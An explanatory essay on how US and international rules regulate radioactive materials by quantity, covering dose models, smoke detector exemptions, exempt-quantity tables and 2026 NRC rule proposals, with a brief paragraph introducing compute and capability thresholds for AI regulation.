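# Quantity-based tiers for radioactive materials, and what they show about compute and capability thresholds for AI

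## Activity, dose and the idea of regulating by amount

United States law sorts radioactive materials largely by amount. No one needs a license to buy or keep a household smoke detector, which contains roughly one microcurie of americium-241. A hospital that irradiates blood before transfusion may own a machine with some 3,000 curies of cesium-137, about three billion times as many curies. That hospital must have a license, vet the staff who can reach the machine unescorted, and guard the machine against theft. In its public guide *Categories of radiation sources*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency for civilian nuclear materials, lists irradiators among the typical uses of its most dangerous category. A person who stayed close to that much unshielded material for a few minutes to an hour would probably die.

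### Activity and half-life

The curie (Ci) and the becquerel (Bq) are units of activity, the number of decays per second in a sample. One becquerel is one decay per second. One curie is 37 billion becquerels, so a microcurie, a millionth of a curie, is 37,000 Bq.

Every radionuclide, meaning a particular radioactive form of an element, has a half-life, the time in which half of its atoms decay. Americium-241 has a half-life of about 432 years, cesium-137 one of 30 years, and iodine-131, which doctors give to patients with thyroid disease, one of eight days. Activity falls at the same rate, so a source that starts with activity A₀ has A₀ × (1/2)^(t/T) left after a time t, where T is the half-life. The hospital's 3,000 curies of cesium will fall to 1,500 curies in 30 years, while a vial of iodine-131 will fall to about a thousandth of its original activity in 80 days.

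Weight is a poor guide to activity. Atoms with a short half-life decay sooner, so it takes fewer of them to produce a given activity. A gram of americium-241 has an activity of about 3.4 curies, while a gram of cesium-137 has about 87. The americium in the smoke detector weighs about a third of a microgram, and the cesium-137 in the irradiator weighs about 35 grams.

Both devices contain a sealed source, which is radioactive material enclosed in a capsule or bonded in solid form so that it does not escape in normal use. An intact source can irradiate people only from outside the body. Once someone breaks it open, the material can also enter people's bodies, which is far worse for some radionuclides.

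### From activity to dose

While activity describes a radioactive source, dose measures what a body receives from it. Radiation deposits energy in tissue, and the energy per kilogram is measured in grays (one gray is one joule per kilogram). Multiplying that figure by factors for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs it reached gives the effective dose, in sieverts (Sv). In a proposed rule of July 2026, the NRC describes effective dose as translating the risk from any exposure into an equivalent dose to the whole body. American rules still use an older unit, the rem. One sievert is 100 rem, so one millisievert (mSv) is 100 millirem. The NRC's annual limits are 5 rem (50 mSv) for a worker and 100 millirem (1 mSv) for a member of the public.

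Two sources of equal activity can give very different doses. Americium-241 emits mostly alpha particles, which stop in a sheet of paper or the dead outer layer of the skin, so a smoke detector on the ceiling gives the people below it almost no dose. If someone inhales americium dust, each alpha particle deposits all its energy in a few living cells, and the dose calculation weights that energy twenty times as heavily as energy from gamma rays. The gamma rays from cesium-137's decay can cross a room and pass through a body, so a large source can injure people who never touch it.

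Energy matters as well. A decay of cobalt-60, a common industrial source, releases about 2.5 million electronvolts as gamma rays. A decay of tritium, the radioactive hydrogen in some exit signs, releases an average of about 6,000 electronvolts in an electron too weak to get through the skin. Half-life determines how long an intake continues to do harm. Americium that settles in bone irradiates it for the rest of the person's life, while iodine-131 is almost completely gone in a few months.

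A single limit in curies for all radionuclides would be far too strict for tritium or much too loose for americium, so regulators write tables with a separate figure for each one. For dangerous sources, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives each radionuclide a D-value, the activity that could cause severe injury if the source were not under control.

### Injuries with a threshold, and cancer

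Burns and radiation sickness appear only above a certain dose, because a tissue has to lose a great many cells before it fails. Above that threshold, a larger dose makes the injury worse. A regulator can find the threshold by observation and set a limit some margin below it, with high confidence that nobody who stays under the limit will suffer the injury. The NRC cites its skin dose limit as an example. For cataracts, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent expert body, puts the threshold at about 0.5 gray to the lens of the eye, although some research suggests that cataracts may not have a clear threshold.

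A larger dose of radiation raises the probability of cancer but does not affect its severity. When the NRC last overhauled its standards, in 1991, it adopted the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, in which the added risk is proportional to the dose and no dose, however small, is free of risk. Radiation protection specialists commonly put the added risk of fatal cancer at about 5 percent per sievert. At that rate, 1 mSv adds about 1 in 20,000 to a person's lifetime risk.

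Nobody has observed the low-dose end of this line, because the predicted effect there is smaller than the chance variation in cancer deaths. In a group of 100,000 people, about 20,000 will die of solid cancers without any added radiation, going by the 20 percent share that the NRC cites for the United States, and chance alone will typically move that count by about 130 in either direction. If each person receives 100 mSv, the model predicts 500 extra deaths, which a good study could detect. At 10 mSv it predicts 50, too few to distinguish from chance even before allowing for differences in smoking or diet. The data on atomic bomb survivors are consistent with this. According to the ICRP, their risk from solid cancers is proportional to dose down to about 100 milligray, and below that, statistical variation increasingly hides any effect.

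At doses too low for the data to settle the question, scientists argue from biology. Cells repair damaged DNA, so scientists often assume that risk rises less steeply at low doses. But a true threshold would exist only if repair were totally effective at low doses or a single track of radiation could do no harm, and NRC staff judged in 2012 that a threshold was unlikely. *Issues in Interpreting Epidemiologic Studies* (2020), an analysis of low-dose data that the NRC cites, concluded that a threshold, if one exists, would be no higher than 1 rem, a fifth of the annual limit for workers.

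Some people believe the opposite, that small doses are beneficial. In 2015 petitioners cited this belief in asking the NRC to abandon the LNT model, double the worker limit to 10 rem and allow the public to receive as much as workers. The NRC refused in *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2021), because it had found no compelling evidence that small doses are beneficial and no authoritative scientific body that supported the idea as a basis for regulation.

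If risk falls smoothly with dose, the dose-risk curve doesn't show where a license should become necessary, so someone has to decide how small a risk can be left unregulated. The NRC set its 1991 limit for workers so that the risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer roughly matched the risk of death on the job in industries without radiation. In the same period, the ICRP cut its recommended limit from 5 rem a year to an average of 2, while the NRC, citing its regulatory experience, stayed at 5. The two bodies had much the same science but chose limits that differ by a factor of 2.5. Exempting a consumer product requires the same sort of decision at low doses, where the evidence is weakest.

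### The July 2026 proposal

The White House has since pressed the NRC to draw a clearer line between safe and unsafe doses. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which gave the agency 18 months to complete a wholesale revision of its regulations. Most of the NRC's 2026 rulemakings come from the order, including those on exemptions, materials licensing and the security of large sources. According to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026), the agency's schedule in March had 21 proposed rules coming out through July. Section 5(b) directs the NRC to reconsider the LNT model, which the order calls "flawed" (as the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* notes), and to "specifically consider adopting determinate radiation limits".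 For cancer, such a limit would be a dose below which the regulator treats exposure as safe.

In the proposed rule it published on 15 July 2026, the NRC found no scientific consensus on a dose below which radiation causes no cancer. It concluded that the evidence does not support a simple "go/no-go" limit, and kept the linear model as the most appropriate one available.

The agency does propose to drop the requirement to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", or ALARA. Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that operators must at present stay under the dose limits and also keep trying to reduce doses further. This follows from the LNT model, because if every dose carries some risk, every reduction has some benefit. The NRC complains that nobody could tell when a licensee had done enough. Inspectors could enforce the rule unevenly,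 and companies generally set spending benchmarks well above the NRC's own figure for what a reduction is worth.

The agency would replace ALARA with a "graded approach to dose management", in which duties start at fixed doses below the limit. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls the proposal potentially the most significant revision of these standards since 1991 and sets out the steps in a summary, also carried by Mondaq (2026). A worker expected to receive more than 100 millirem a year must get radiation training, and above 500 millirem the employer must monitor that worker's dose individually. Both duties already exist. For the public, one acceptable approach would be to skip analysis of projected doses under 25 millirem a year and, from that level up, to weigh the cost of further protection against its benefit. An example of a reasonable cost is $5,200 per person-rem, where a person-rem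 is one rem to one person or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people.

That price shows how much the NRC still relies on the linear model. At 5 percent per sievert, a person-rem corresponds to 0.0005 expected deaths, so $5,200 per person-rem is roughly $10 million for each death averted. This calculation makes sense only if a rem spread over many people does as much harm as a rem to one of them, as the LNT model assumes. The 25-millirem cutoff is an administrative floor, and the agency does not claim that a dose just below it is harmless.

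The NRC's proposal would keep the basic radiation dose limits but make them easier to exceed. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said in the press release that "our radiation dose limits remain unchanged", but a worker could receive up to twice the annual limit in one year, provided the total over five years stayed within five times that limit, and a facility could apply for a higher public limit case by case. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* that the agency confirmed the science behind ALARA while abandoning ALARA itself.

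The NRC replies that the limits are well below levels associated with health effects, according to *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026). That reply fits poorly with a model in which no dose is harmless. The agency's economic case is also modest so far. It expects the industry to save about $9.5 million a year, which is little if ALARA has really held back nuclear power, though it says it could not quantify every benefit.

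The rule is not final. Comments closed on 31 August 2026. In February, the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) scheduled the final version for 23 November, the executive order's deadline. But as of 1 September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which takes its dates from the NRC's planning site, listed 17 February 2027. Until a final rule takes effect, ALARA still applies to the companies and hospitals that the NRC licenses. The Energy Department, which runs its own nuclear sites, dropped ALARA in January 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

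### The ladder of tiers

The rules on possession divide the continuous curve into steps. Most of them concern byproduct material, the legal class that covers most radioactive material made in reactors and accelerators for industry, medicine and consumer products. The National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Expanding Exemptions from Materials Licensing* (2026) explains that a person needs no license to possess up to a listed quantity of each radionuclide, but generally needs a specific license for more than that. Certain products and devices have their own tiers. Either the NRC or an Agreement State, a state that has taken over most of this work from the NRC, issues the license.

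| Tier | What the holder needs | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt product | No license; the first distributor usually has one | Smoke detector |
| Exempt quantity | No license, up to a listed activity for each radionuclide | Small source for testing instruments |
| General license | No case-by-case approval; the regulation itself permits possession on set conditions | Some industrial gauges |
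| Specific license | Approval of a named applicant after review | Hospital or factory with larger sources |
| Specific license with added security | The same approval, plus protection against theft | Industrial radiography source, blood irradiator |

Alongside these legal tiers, the IAEA ranks sources in five categories, from Category 5, which cannot cause permanent injury, up to Category 1. Only Categories 1 and 2 appear in the NRC's requirements, and they make up the bottom row of the table.

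Governments that want to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) also look for thresholds, because they cannot examine every model and nobody has found a natural point at which a model becomes dangerous. Some set a compute threshold, which is based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Others, along with several AI developers, prefer a capability threshold, which is based on what a model has shown it can do or what evaluators judge it can do. Both thresholds are harder to enforce for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, because the developers cannot recall the copies.

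## Smoke detectors: a product anyone may own

The smoke detector is the most familiar exempt product. Americans had more than 100 million in use by 2007. The most common type, the ionization detector, uses a small radioactive source to sense smoke.

The plastic housing contains a chamber, open to the air, that holds a speck of americium-241 and two electrodes. The americium emits alpha particles, which knock electrons off the air molecules they hit. Those molecules become positive ions, and other molecules pick up the free electrons and become negative ions. The electrodes attract the ions, so a small, steady current flows across the chamber. When smoke drifts in, ions attach to the smoke particles, which are far heavier than air molecules and barely move. The current drops, and the circuit sounds the alarm.

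According to the NRC's *Smoke Detectors* (2025), a backgrounder for the public, the Swiss physicist Walter Jaeger discovered the effect by accident in the late 1930s while trying to build a sensor for poison gas. The sensor failed to register small amounts of gas, but when he lit a cigarette in frustration, the smoke moved the meter.

Americium suits smoke detectors because its alpha particles travel only a few inches. They heavily ionize the air in a small chamber but cannot get through the housing. Americium's long half-life also keeps the current steady, since the source loses less than 2 percent of its activity in ten years. Early detectors used radium-226, which gives off much more penetrating radiation.

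### Amount, form and purpose

The exemption is in section 30.15(a)(7) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR), which contains the NRC's rules. It covers ionization smoke detectors that each contain at most 1 microcurie of americium-241 in the form of a foil and are "designed to protect life and property from fires" (eCFR, *Certain items containing byproduct material*).

The foil that seals in a smoke detector's americium matters as much as the quantity, a microcurie. The manufacturer sandwiches the americium between two layers of metal and rolls them thin, and breaking the seal takes deliberate force, such as a hammer blow. A microcurie of loose americium dust is more than 100 times what the NRC lets a worker inhale in a year. A separate table covers exempt quantities of loose material.

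The exemption also depends on a product's purpose. The same section exempts radiation meters that contain small calibration sources, but allows only 0.05 microcuries of americium per source, a twentieth of what a smoke detector may hold. The smoke detector exemption would not cover a toy with an identical foil. Limits for other products depend on their radionuclide and use. A watch may contain 25 millicuries of tritium, 25,000 times the activity allowed in a smoke detector, because tritium's radiation is so weak.

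### From general license to exemption

In 1963 the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated nuclear materials until the NRC took over in 1975, granted the first license to distribute radioactive smoke detectors. Five years later companies were distributing about 30,000 americium units a year, almost none of them to homes. A typical system connected 15 to 20 ceiling units to an alarm panel and cost about $2,500 before installation. Most users operated under a general license, which is one step stricter than exemption.

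Three manufacturers asked the Atomic Energy Commission to drop that requirement. Its staff paper on their petitions, *Proposed Amendments to 10 CFR Parts 30 and 32* (1968), reported that companies were developing home units that would sell for less than $50 and simply hang on a wall. The staff concluded that widespread home use was feasible only if the buyers were exempt.

The Commission created the exemption in April 1969, as a "class exemption" for detectors of smoke and dangerous gases. It had no limit in curies. A manufacturer could choose the radionuclide and the amount, provided it could show that people's doses would stay low enough. The staff's draft set three limits for the whole body:

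| Situation | Dose limit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary use and disposal, typical member of the most exposed group | 5 millirem a year |
| Ordinary use and disposal, any individual | 500 millirem a year |
| Severe accident or fire | 15 rem |

The first figure was about 1 percent of the public dose limit that international and federal advisers then recommended. The limits are higher for less likely situations.

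The model on sale in 1968 contained 80 microcuries of americium. Manufacturers later used far less. *Assessment of radiation doses from residential smoke detectors that contain americium-241*, an early study of home detectors, assumed 3 microcuries in each. By 2006, nearly every approved model held 1 microcurie or less in a foil.

Once the designs had converged, the NRC could write a simpler rule. It had reviewed dose calculations for many similar detectors, always with the same result. It proposed the present exemption in January 2006 and adopted it in *Exemptions From Licensing, General Licenses, and Distribution of Byproduct Material* (2007), which took effect on 17 December 2007. Of the 106 models then approved, 97 appeared to qualify. Companies whose products met the three conditions no longer had to submit dose calculations or have each model separately reviewed for safety and registered,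 so they could also expect lower fees.

The 1-microcurie limit is therefore a poor guide to where danger begins. In 1968 the staff thought even the 80-microcurie detectors could probably meet the dose limits. The NRC picked an amount that it already knew to be safe and that covered most of the market. A company that wants to sell a detector with 4 microcuries, or with nickel-63 instead of americium, can still use the 1969 exemption, but it has to do the dose calculations.

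### Doses at home, in a fire and in the trash

The Commission had created most of its product exemptions by 1970, and the NRC reviewed them in the 1990s. It published the results in *Systematic Radiological Assessment of Exemptions for Source and Byproduct Materials* (2001), usually known as NUREG-1717. The analysts assessed each product's distribution, transport, use and disposal, as well as accidents and misuse. They calculated the doses from models of how people would behave around the products.

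A person who installs two smoke detectors and sleeps eight hours a day in a bedroom with one of them two meters away would receive about 0.001 millirem a year, according to *Smoke Detector (1970s)*, a page by Oak Ridge Associated Universities (ORAU). ORAU also cites an estimate of 0.0013 microrem per hour at one meter from a 1-microcurie detector, which allows a rough check. Doubling the distance cuts the rate to a quarter, and eight hours a day comes to 2,920 hours a year, so the sleeper would receive just under one microrem (0.001 millirem).

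The NRC's backgrounder gives a slightly higher ceiling for the household, along with the results for a teacher who takes a detector apart to show a class:

| Scenario | Calculated dose |
|---|---|
| Living with two detectors for a year | Less than 0.002 millirem |
| Keeping the bare source in a classroom for a year | 0.009 millirem |
| Handling it for 10 hours a year | 0.001 millirem |
| Swallowing it | 600 millirem |

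The Health Physics Society, a professional body for radiation safety, puts natural background radiation at about 10 microsieverts (1 millirem) a day. At that rate, a person receives the household dose in about three minutes, so the backgrounder's figure of about 12 hours for someone on the East Coast can't be right.

Swallowing the source is the only item in the table that would exceed the annual dose limit for a member of the public. The teacher would receive six times that limit, which would not cause radiation sickness but, on the linear model, would add about 1 in 3,300 to the lifetime risk of fatal cancer.

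A house fire is a more plausible way for americium to get into someone's body. A report in the NRC's public files describes laboratory tests of sources, followed by tests of complete detectors in case the burning plastic made the foil release more americium. The NRC now says that a source would release less than 0.1 percent of its activity in a fire. Two detectors would therefore release at most 74 becquerels, most of which would disperse with the smoke or stay in the debris. If someone inhaled 1 percent of those 74 becquerels, the dose would be roughly 9 millirem, using the standard factor for inhaled americium from the period of NUREG-1717.

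Disposal is harder to analyze because nobody knows where an old detector will end up. The Commission's staff conceded in 1968 that it could not practically control disposal and expected most units to go to landfills with ordinary trash. In 1979 an analysis for the NRC found that Americans could safely throw away 10 million detectors a year. *Assessment of radiation doses* estimated that disposing of the same number, with 3 microcuries in each, would cause internal doses of between 0.0006 and 8 millirem, depending on the scenario. If dose rises in proportion to activity, the highest estimate for 1-microcurie detectors would be below 3 millirem. That is still more than a thousand times the dose from living with two detectors, so disposal of an ordinary detector matters more than its use.

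The NRC has since said that it will not rely on NUREG-1717 alone for new rules. The report used distribution data from the early 1990s, and the zirconium industry objected that its assumptions greatly overstated the doses to workers who handle zirconium dust. The uncertainty hardly matters for smoke detectors. Even if the household figure were a hundred times too low, the true dose would be 0.2 millirem a year, 4% of the 5-millirem limit for routine use.

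### The distributor's license

The owner of a smoke detector has no duties under the NRC's rules. The owner doesn't have to register it, test it for leaks, keep records or return it, and may sell it or give it away.

The exemption does not cover anyone who puts the americium into a detector or makes the first sale, including an importer. They need a specific license, which the NRC's *License-Exempt Consumer Product Uses of Radioactive Material* calls an "exempt distribution" or "E" license. A manufacturer in an Agreement State may get its license to handle the americium from the state, but only the NRC can license it to distribute the finished detectors to the public.

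The company must submit its design, and the NRC can issue the license only after finding that the americium will stay contained under the most severe conditions likely in normal use and handling. The company must then control the quality of production, keep records, and label the product. Since January 1981, the NRC's *Specific Domestic Licenses to Manufacture or Transfer Certain Items Containing Byproduct Material* has required both the detector and its packaging to state that the detector contains radioactive material. The label on the detector must also identify the material and its activity.

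The 1969 exemption requires more. The Commission's draft required applicants to report how easily the material dissolves in water and body fluids, the radiation level at one and ten centimeters from the surface, the results of prototype tests, and the total amount of radioactive material they expected to distribute in detectors each year. The NRC now lists approved models in a national registry that state regulators can consult.

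This arrangement lets the NRC regulate a small number of companies instead of tens of millions of households. It also means that nearly all the protection has to be built into the product before it is sold. If a design turned out to be defective, the agency could act against the distributor, but it has no list of buyers.

### Unreasonable risk and the combined dose

Under section 81 of the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC may exempt a product only if it finds that the exemption "will not constitute an unreasonable risk" to national security or to public health and safety. That wording permits some risk, and the agency has always weighed that risk against the benefit. In 1968, the Commission's staff wrote that the benefit of these detectors offset the small radiation risk. In the 1979 analysis, the NRC cited estimates that smoke detectors could prevent 41 to 89 percent of deaths in residential fires.

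If each of about 340 million Americans received the full 0.002 millirem a year, their combined annual dose would be 680 person-rem, which under the linear model corresponds to roughly one cancer death every three years. Many specialists would object to multiplying so small a dose by so many people, but even if the estimate is right, the deaths are far fewer than the thousands of lives that the NRC credits smoke detectors with saving.

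Those lives are not all a benefit of americium, though. Photoelectric detectors sense smoke with a beam of light and contain no radioactive material, so the fair comparison is between the two types. Ionization detectors generally respond faster to flaming fires and photoelectric ones to smoldering fires, so americium's advantage is real but much smaller than the 1979 figures suggest. With doses this low, a modest benefit is enough for the NRC to allow a product even if a substitute exists.

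A product can pass this test and still add to a larger problem, because people own many products. As the NRC (2012) explained when it later revised the exemptions, its consumer product policy requires the agency to consider the products' total effect on the public. In 1969, a person would have needed a hundred products, each giving the maximum dose of 5 millirem a year, to reach the public limit of 500 millirem a year. The public limit is now 100 millirem a year, so twenty such products would reach it.

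NUREG-1717 found no significant problem with the exemptions as people were using them, and the public's likely doses were in line with NRC policy. For some products, likely doses were much lower than the rules would permit, either because manufacturers used much less material than the limit allowed or because hardly anyone sold the product. An unused exemption could lead to exposure if a company started using it again. In 2007 the NRC deleted several, including those for illuminated car locks and thermostat dials. It also removed one for resins containing scandium-46, which oil companies could use to hold back sand in wells, after preliminary estimates suggested doses too high for an exempt product.

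### The proposal to end transfer reports

To estimate the combined dose, the NRC needs to know how many products are in circulation. Since their owners are anonymous, it relies on the distributors, who report how many units and how much radioactive material they have transferred.

Distributors originally filed these reports every year. In 1983 the NRC switched to every five years to reduce paperwork, and companies often forgot to file, which made the doses in NUREG-1717 harder to calculate and less certain. In 2007 the agency went back to annual reports, arguing that they would be easier to prepare and would give it a better picture of people's exposure to several products at once.

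In May 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed to end distributors' annual reports, as part of a wider revision of its rules on byproduct material. Distributors would still keep the records and have to provide them on request. The agency says that even with annual filing, the reports have been incomplete, late and inconsistent since 2013, and that it has seldom used them. It also says it already has decades of data to fill gaps in its dose estimates.

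The NRC once cited missing and late reports as a reason to require reports more often, and it now cites them as a reason to stop requiring them. The change would probably do little harm for smoke detectors, since their doses are well understood and would remain trivial if sales doubled. Well over a million detectors would be needed to match the americium in one dangerous source. The annual reports matter more for a new product, or for an old one whose sales suddenly rise. Under the proposal, the NRC could still obtain the figures, but it would first have to suspect that something had changed.

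Comments closed on 2 July 2026, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance lists 31 March 2027 as the expected date of the final rule. If that date holds, distributors will still have to report their 2026 transfers by 31 January.

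## The exempt-quantity table and its 2026 revision

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission exempts smoke detectors based on their design and purpose as well as their activity, but it exempts loose material and small test sources based almost entirely on activity. Its *§ 30.18 Exempt quantities* lets anyone own byproduct material without a license in "individual quantities", provided each is within the limit for its radionuclide in a table called Schedule B. Typical owners are teachers who use a small disk of cesium-137 for classroom demonstrations and technicians who check radiation meters against a source of known strength.

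eCFR's *§ 30.71 Schedule B* lists about 185 radionuclides but uses only five limits, from 0.1 to 1,000 microcuries, each ten times the last. The limit is 1,000 microcuries for tritium, 10 for cesium-137, 1 for cobalt-60 and 0.1 for strontium-90. Any radionuclide not listed has a limit of 0.1 microcuries, unless it emits alpha particles, in which case no quantity is exempt. Americium-241 is an unlisted alpha emitter, so although anyone may own a microcurie of it in a smoke detector, owning the same amount outside a detector would require some other authorization.

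### How the Commission chose the amounts

The Atomic Energy Commission created the exemption in April 1970, a year after it exempted smoke detectors. Until then, people had held similar amounts under a general license. For each radionuclide the Commission worked out two quantities and, as the NRC later explained, used the smaller:

- the amount a person would inhale in a year of breathing air at the highest average concentration then permitted for the public
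- for gamma emitters, the amount that would produce 1 milliroentgen an hour (roughly 1 millirem an hour) at ten centimeters

One microcurie of cobalt-60 produces about 0.13 milliroentgens an hour at ten centimeters, so the gamma test alone would have allowed almost 8 microcuries. The table allows only 1, so the inhalation test must have set the limit. The same is true of cesium-137, for which the gamma test would have allowed about 30 microcuries.

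The inhalation test assumes that someone inhales an entire exempt quantity. That person would take in about as much as the rules let a member of the public breathe in over a year when the public limit was 500 millirem. The NRC defends the figures by arguing that nobody is likely to inhale or swallow more than a very small fraction of the material. That is plausible for a sealed disk and less certain for a powder, but Schedule B sets the same limit for both.

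The calculation also depends on the chemical form of the material. The Commission first proposed 1,000 microcuries for carbon-14, based on the air limit for its soluble forms. According to the 1970 notice in the NRC's files, the Commission cut the figure to 100 after also considering insoluble forms.

### The international exemption levels

The IAEA starts from a much lower dose. Its basic safety standards, GSR Part 3 (2014), let a regulator exempt a source if no one is expected to receive an effective dose of more than about 10 microsieverts (1 millirem) a year from it. For unlikely events, the limit is 1 millisievert. On the linear model, a dose of 10 microsieverts adds roughly 1 in 2 million to a person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer.

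*Radiation Protection 65* (1993), prepared for the European Commission, converts that dose into a table of activities. It considers small sources and the doses they could give to workers in normal use, to workers in an accident such as a spill or a fire, and to members of the public after disposal. For each situation, it calculates the dose per becquerel and divides the permitted dose by that figure to get an activity, then keeps the lowest result. It also limits the dose to the skin, which matters for sources that people handle. Every result is rounded to a power of ten. For example, if the worst case for some radionuclide gave 0.0002 microsieverts a year per becquerel, 10 microsieverts would correspond to 50,000 becquerels, which would be rounded to 100,000.

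The IAEA adopted these levels, and the European Union uses them in its own law. Some are lower than the limits in Schedule B and others are higher. The international level for cesium-137 is 10,000 becquerels, or 0.27 microcuries, so the American limit is 37 times higher. For cobalt-60, the international level is 100,000 becquerels, or 2.7 microcuries, which is above the American limit. For tritium, it is 27 times the American limit.

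Like the smoke detector limit, the two tables do not mark the point where danger begins. The IAEA estimates the dose people will probably receive and keeps it trivial. The Atomic Energy Commission considered what would happen if someone inhaled all of the material, and accepted a much larger dose because anyone was so unlikely to receive it. The IAEA's method is easier to check because critics can dispute particular scenarios. The American margin of safety depends on what "very small fraction" means, and the NRC did not quantify it when it explained the limits.

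Another difference is that the exempt activity in GSR Part 3 limits the total amount of a radionuclide on the premises at any one time, while section 30.18 sets a separate limit for each item.

### Small amounts added together

The limit applies to each item, and Section 30.18 sets no maximum number of items. A person could therefore own fifty cesium disks, each exempt, with a combined activity of 500 microcuries.

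In 1970 the Commission dealt with this mainly through the sellers. It barred them from selling more than ten exempt quantities in one transaction and limited radiation at the surface of the package to 0.5 millirem an hour. An exempt quantity could be a mixture, as long as the amounts of each material, taken as fractions of their own limits, added up to no more than one. Half a microcurie of cobalt-60 and 5 microcuries of cesium-137, each half its limit, would together make one exempt quantity. Sellers also had to keep a record of every buyer's name and address, which smoke detector companies do not have to do, and warn buyers, on the label or in a brochure, that "Exempt Quantities Should Not Be Combined".

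David Hahn, a Michigan teenager, collected enough radioactive material in the 1990s to contaminate the shed behind his mother's house. In 1995 a federal Superfund crew dismantled the shed and sent the debris to a disposal site in Utah.

The NRC changed the exemption because companies were selling devices that contained no radioactive material but had room for several exempt sources, which customers bought separately and inserted. The companies selling the sources and those making the empty devices were all complying with the rules, but the assembled device had a stronger source than the exemption allowed, and the NRC had never evaluated it.

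In June 1994 the NRC decided that combining sources in these devices was not a hazard in certain limited circumstances, and took no action. It later worried that users could put in enough sources to reach a level that would normally require a license. Because each source was still exempt, the NRC could not have ensured that people used the device safely or disposed of it properly. Someone might put it in the trash or send it for scrap, where it could contaminate property. On 3 May 1999 the NRC said in a letter that combining sources, or "bundling", was not appropriate. But the text of the exemption still did not prohibit it, and the warning label bound the seller rather than the user.

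The 2007 rule that simplified the smoke detector exemption closed this gap. Under a new paragraph, 30.18(e), nobody may combine exempt quantities "for purposes of producing an increased radiation level" if the total exceeds the Schedule B limit. The NRC made an exception for devices in use before May 1999, because it had no indication that they were causing significant exposures.

The ban depends on why someone puts the sources together. Keeping fifty disks in a drawer remains legal, since the NRC said it did not intend to affect normal storage, but putting them in a holder to make a stronger beam is illegal, even if the radiation a meter away is about the same either way. Schools and laboratories therefore don't have to add up their collections, but there is also no limit on the total they can keep in storage.

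Bundling is an impractical way to assemble a source that the IAEA would class as dangerous. Its D-value for cesium-137 is 0.1 terabecquerels (about 2.7 curies), or 270,000 exempt quantities, so a buyer limited to ten per transaction would need 27,000 purchases. The weakness of the per-item limit matters for much smaller collections, which can still expose their owner or contaminate a building.

### Replacing Schedule B with Appendix C

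On 5 October 2026 the NRC published a rule called "Exemptions From Materials Licensing". It would replace the Schedule B table with a reference to Appendix C of Part 20, which sets the quantity of each radionuclide above which a licensee must label a container (National Law Review, 2026). The NRC argues that the Appendix C values, which are based on dose limits and assumptions about exposure, are a "more risk-informed" way to decide who needs a license.

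When the Commission created the exemption in 1970, it made the Appendix C figures for byproduct material match those in Schedule B. The NRC recalculated Appendix C in its 1991 overhaul of radiation standards but left the exempt-quantity limits in Schedule B unchanged. The 2026 rule would align the two tables again.

The 1991 calculation starts from the annual limit on intake, the amount of a radionuclide that would give a worker the maximum permitted dose for a year if it entered the body. According to the footnote in eCFR's *Appendix C to Part 20*, the NRC took a tenth of the strictest such limit, whether for inhalation or swallowing, and rounded it to the nearest factor of ten. It then "arbitrarily" limited every figure to between 0.001 and 1,000 microcuries. For most radionuclides the worker dose limit is 5 rem, so taking in the unrounded quantity would give a dose of about 500 millirem,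 which equals the public limit in 1970 and is five times today's.

The revision would keep the present limits for nearly 100 of the radionuclides in Schedule B, raise them for about 85, and lower them only for cadmium-109, iridium-192 and zirconium-93. The table below compares five radionuclides, with the IAEA's levels converted to microcuries.

| Radionuclide | Schedule B (µCi) | Appendix C (µCi) | Change | IAEA level (µCi) |
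|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt-60 | 1 | 1 | Stays | 2.7 |
| Cesium-137 | 10 | 10 | Stays | 0.27 |
| Cesium-134 | 1 | 10 | Rises | 0.27 |
| Manganese-54 | 10 | 100 | Rises | 27 |
| Iridium-192 | 10 | 1 | Falls | 0.27 |

The largest increases would be for radionuclides that Schedule B doesn't list. Biologists use phosphorus-33 to label DNA, often in place of phosphorus-32, because its radiation is much weaker. Yet phosphorus-32 has an exempt limit of 10 microcuries, while phosphorus-33 gets the default of 0.1 because it isn't listed. Appendix C would raise the limit for phosphorus-33 to 100 microcuries, a thousandfold increase, and leave phosphorus-32 at 10. In this case, the NRC is clearly right that the revision follows risk more closely. Appendix C covers several times as many radionuclides as Schedule B, so many fewer would depend on a default.

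It also covers alpha emitters. If the exemption includes all of Appendix C, loose americium-241 will have an exempt quantity for the first time, at 0.001 microcuries, a thousandth of what a smoke detector may contain.

The argument is weaker for gamma emitters. Appendix C considers only material that enters the body, and has no equivalent of the 1970 test of radiation at ten centimeters. A bare source with 100 microcuries of manganese-54, the proposed limit, would give almost 5 milliroentgens an hour at that distance, about five times what the test allowed. Someone who worked full time one meter from it would receive about 65 millirem in the first year. That is within the public limit of 100 millirem, but far above the 1 millirem on which the IAEA bases its levels. Few people would sit beside such a source all year, and manganese-54 loses half its activity in about ten months. Still, Appendix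 C is an odd choice for small sealed sources, because people are much more likely to carry or sit near them than to swallow them.

Most of the radionuclides whose limits would rise a hundredfold have half-lives of less than a day, so their activity soon disappears. Krypton-85 has a half-life of almost 11 years, but its limit would also rise, from 100 to 1,000 microcuries. The body hardly absorbs this noble gas, and the NRC has no annual limit on intake for it, so the new figure comes from the arbitrary ceiling.

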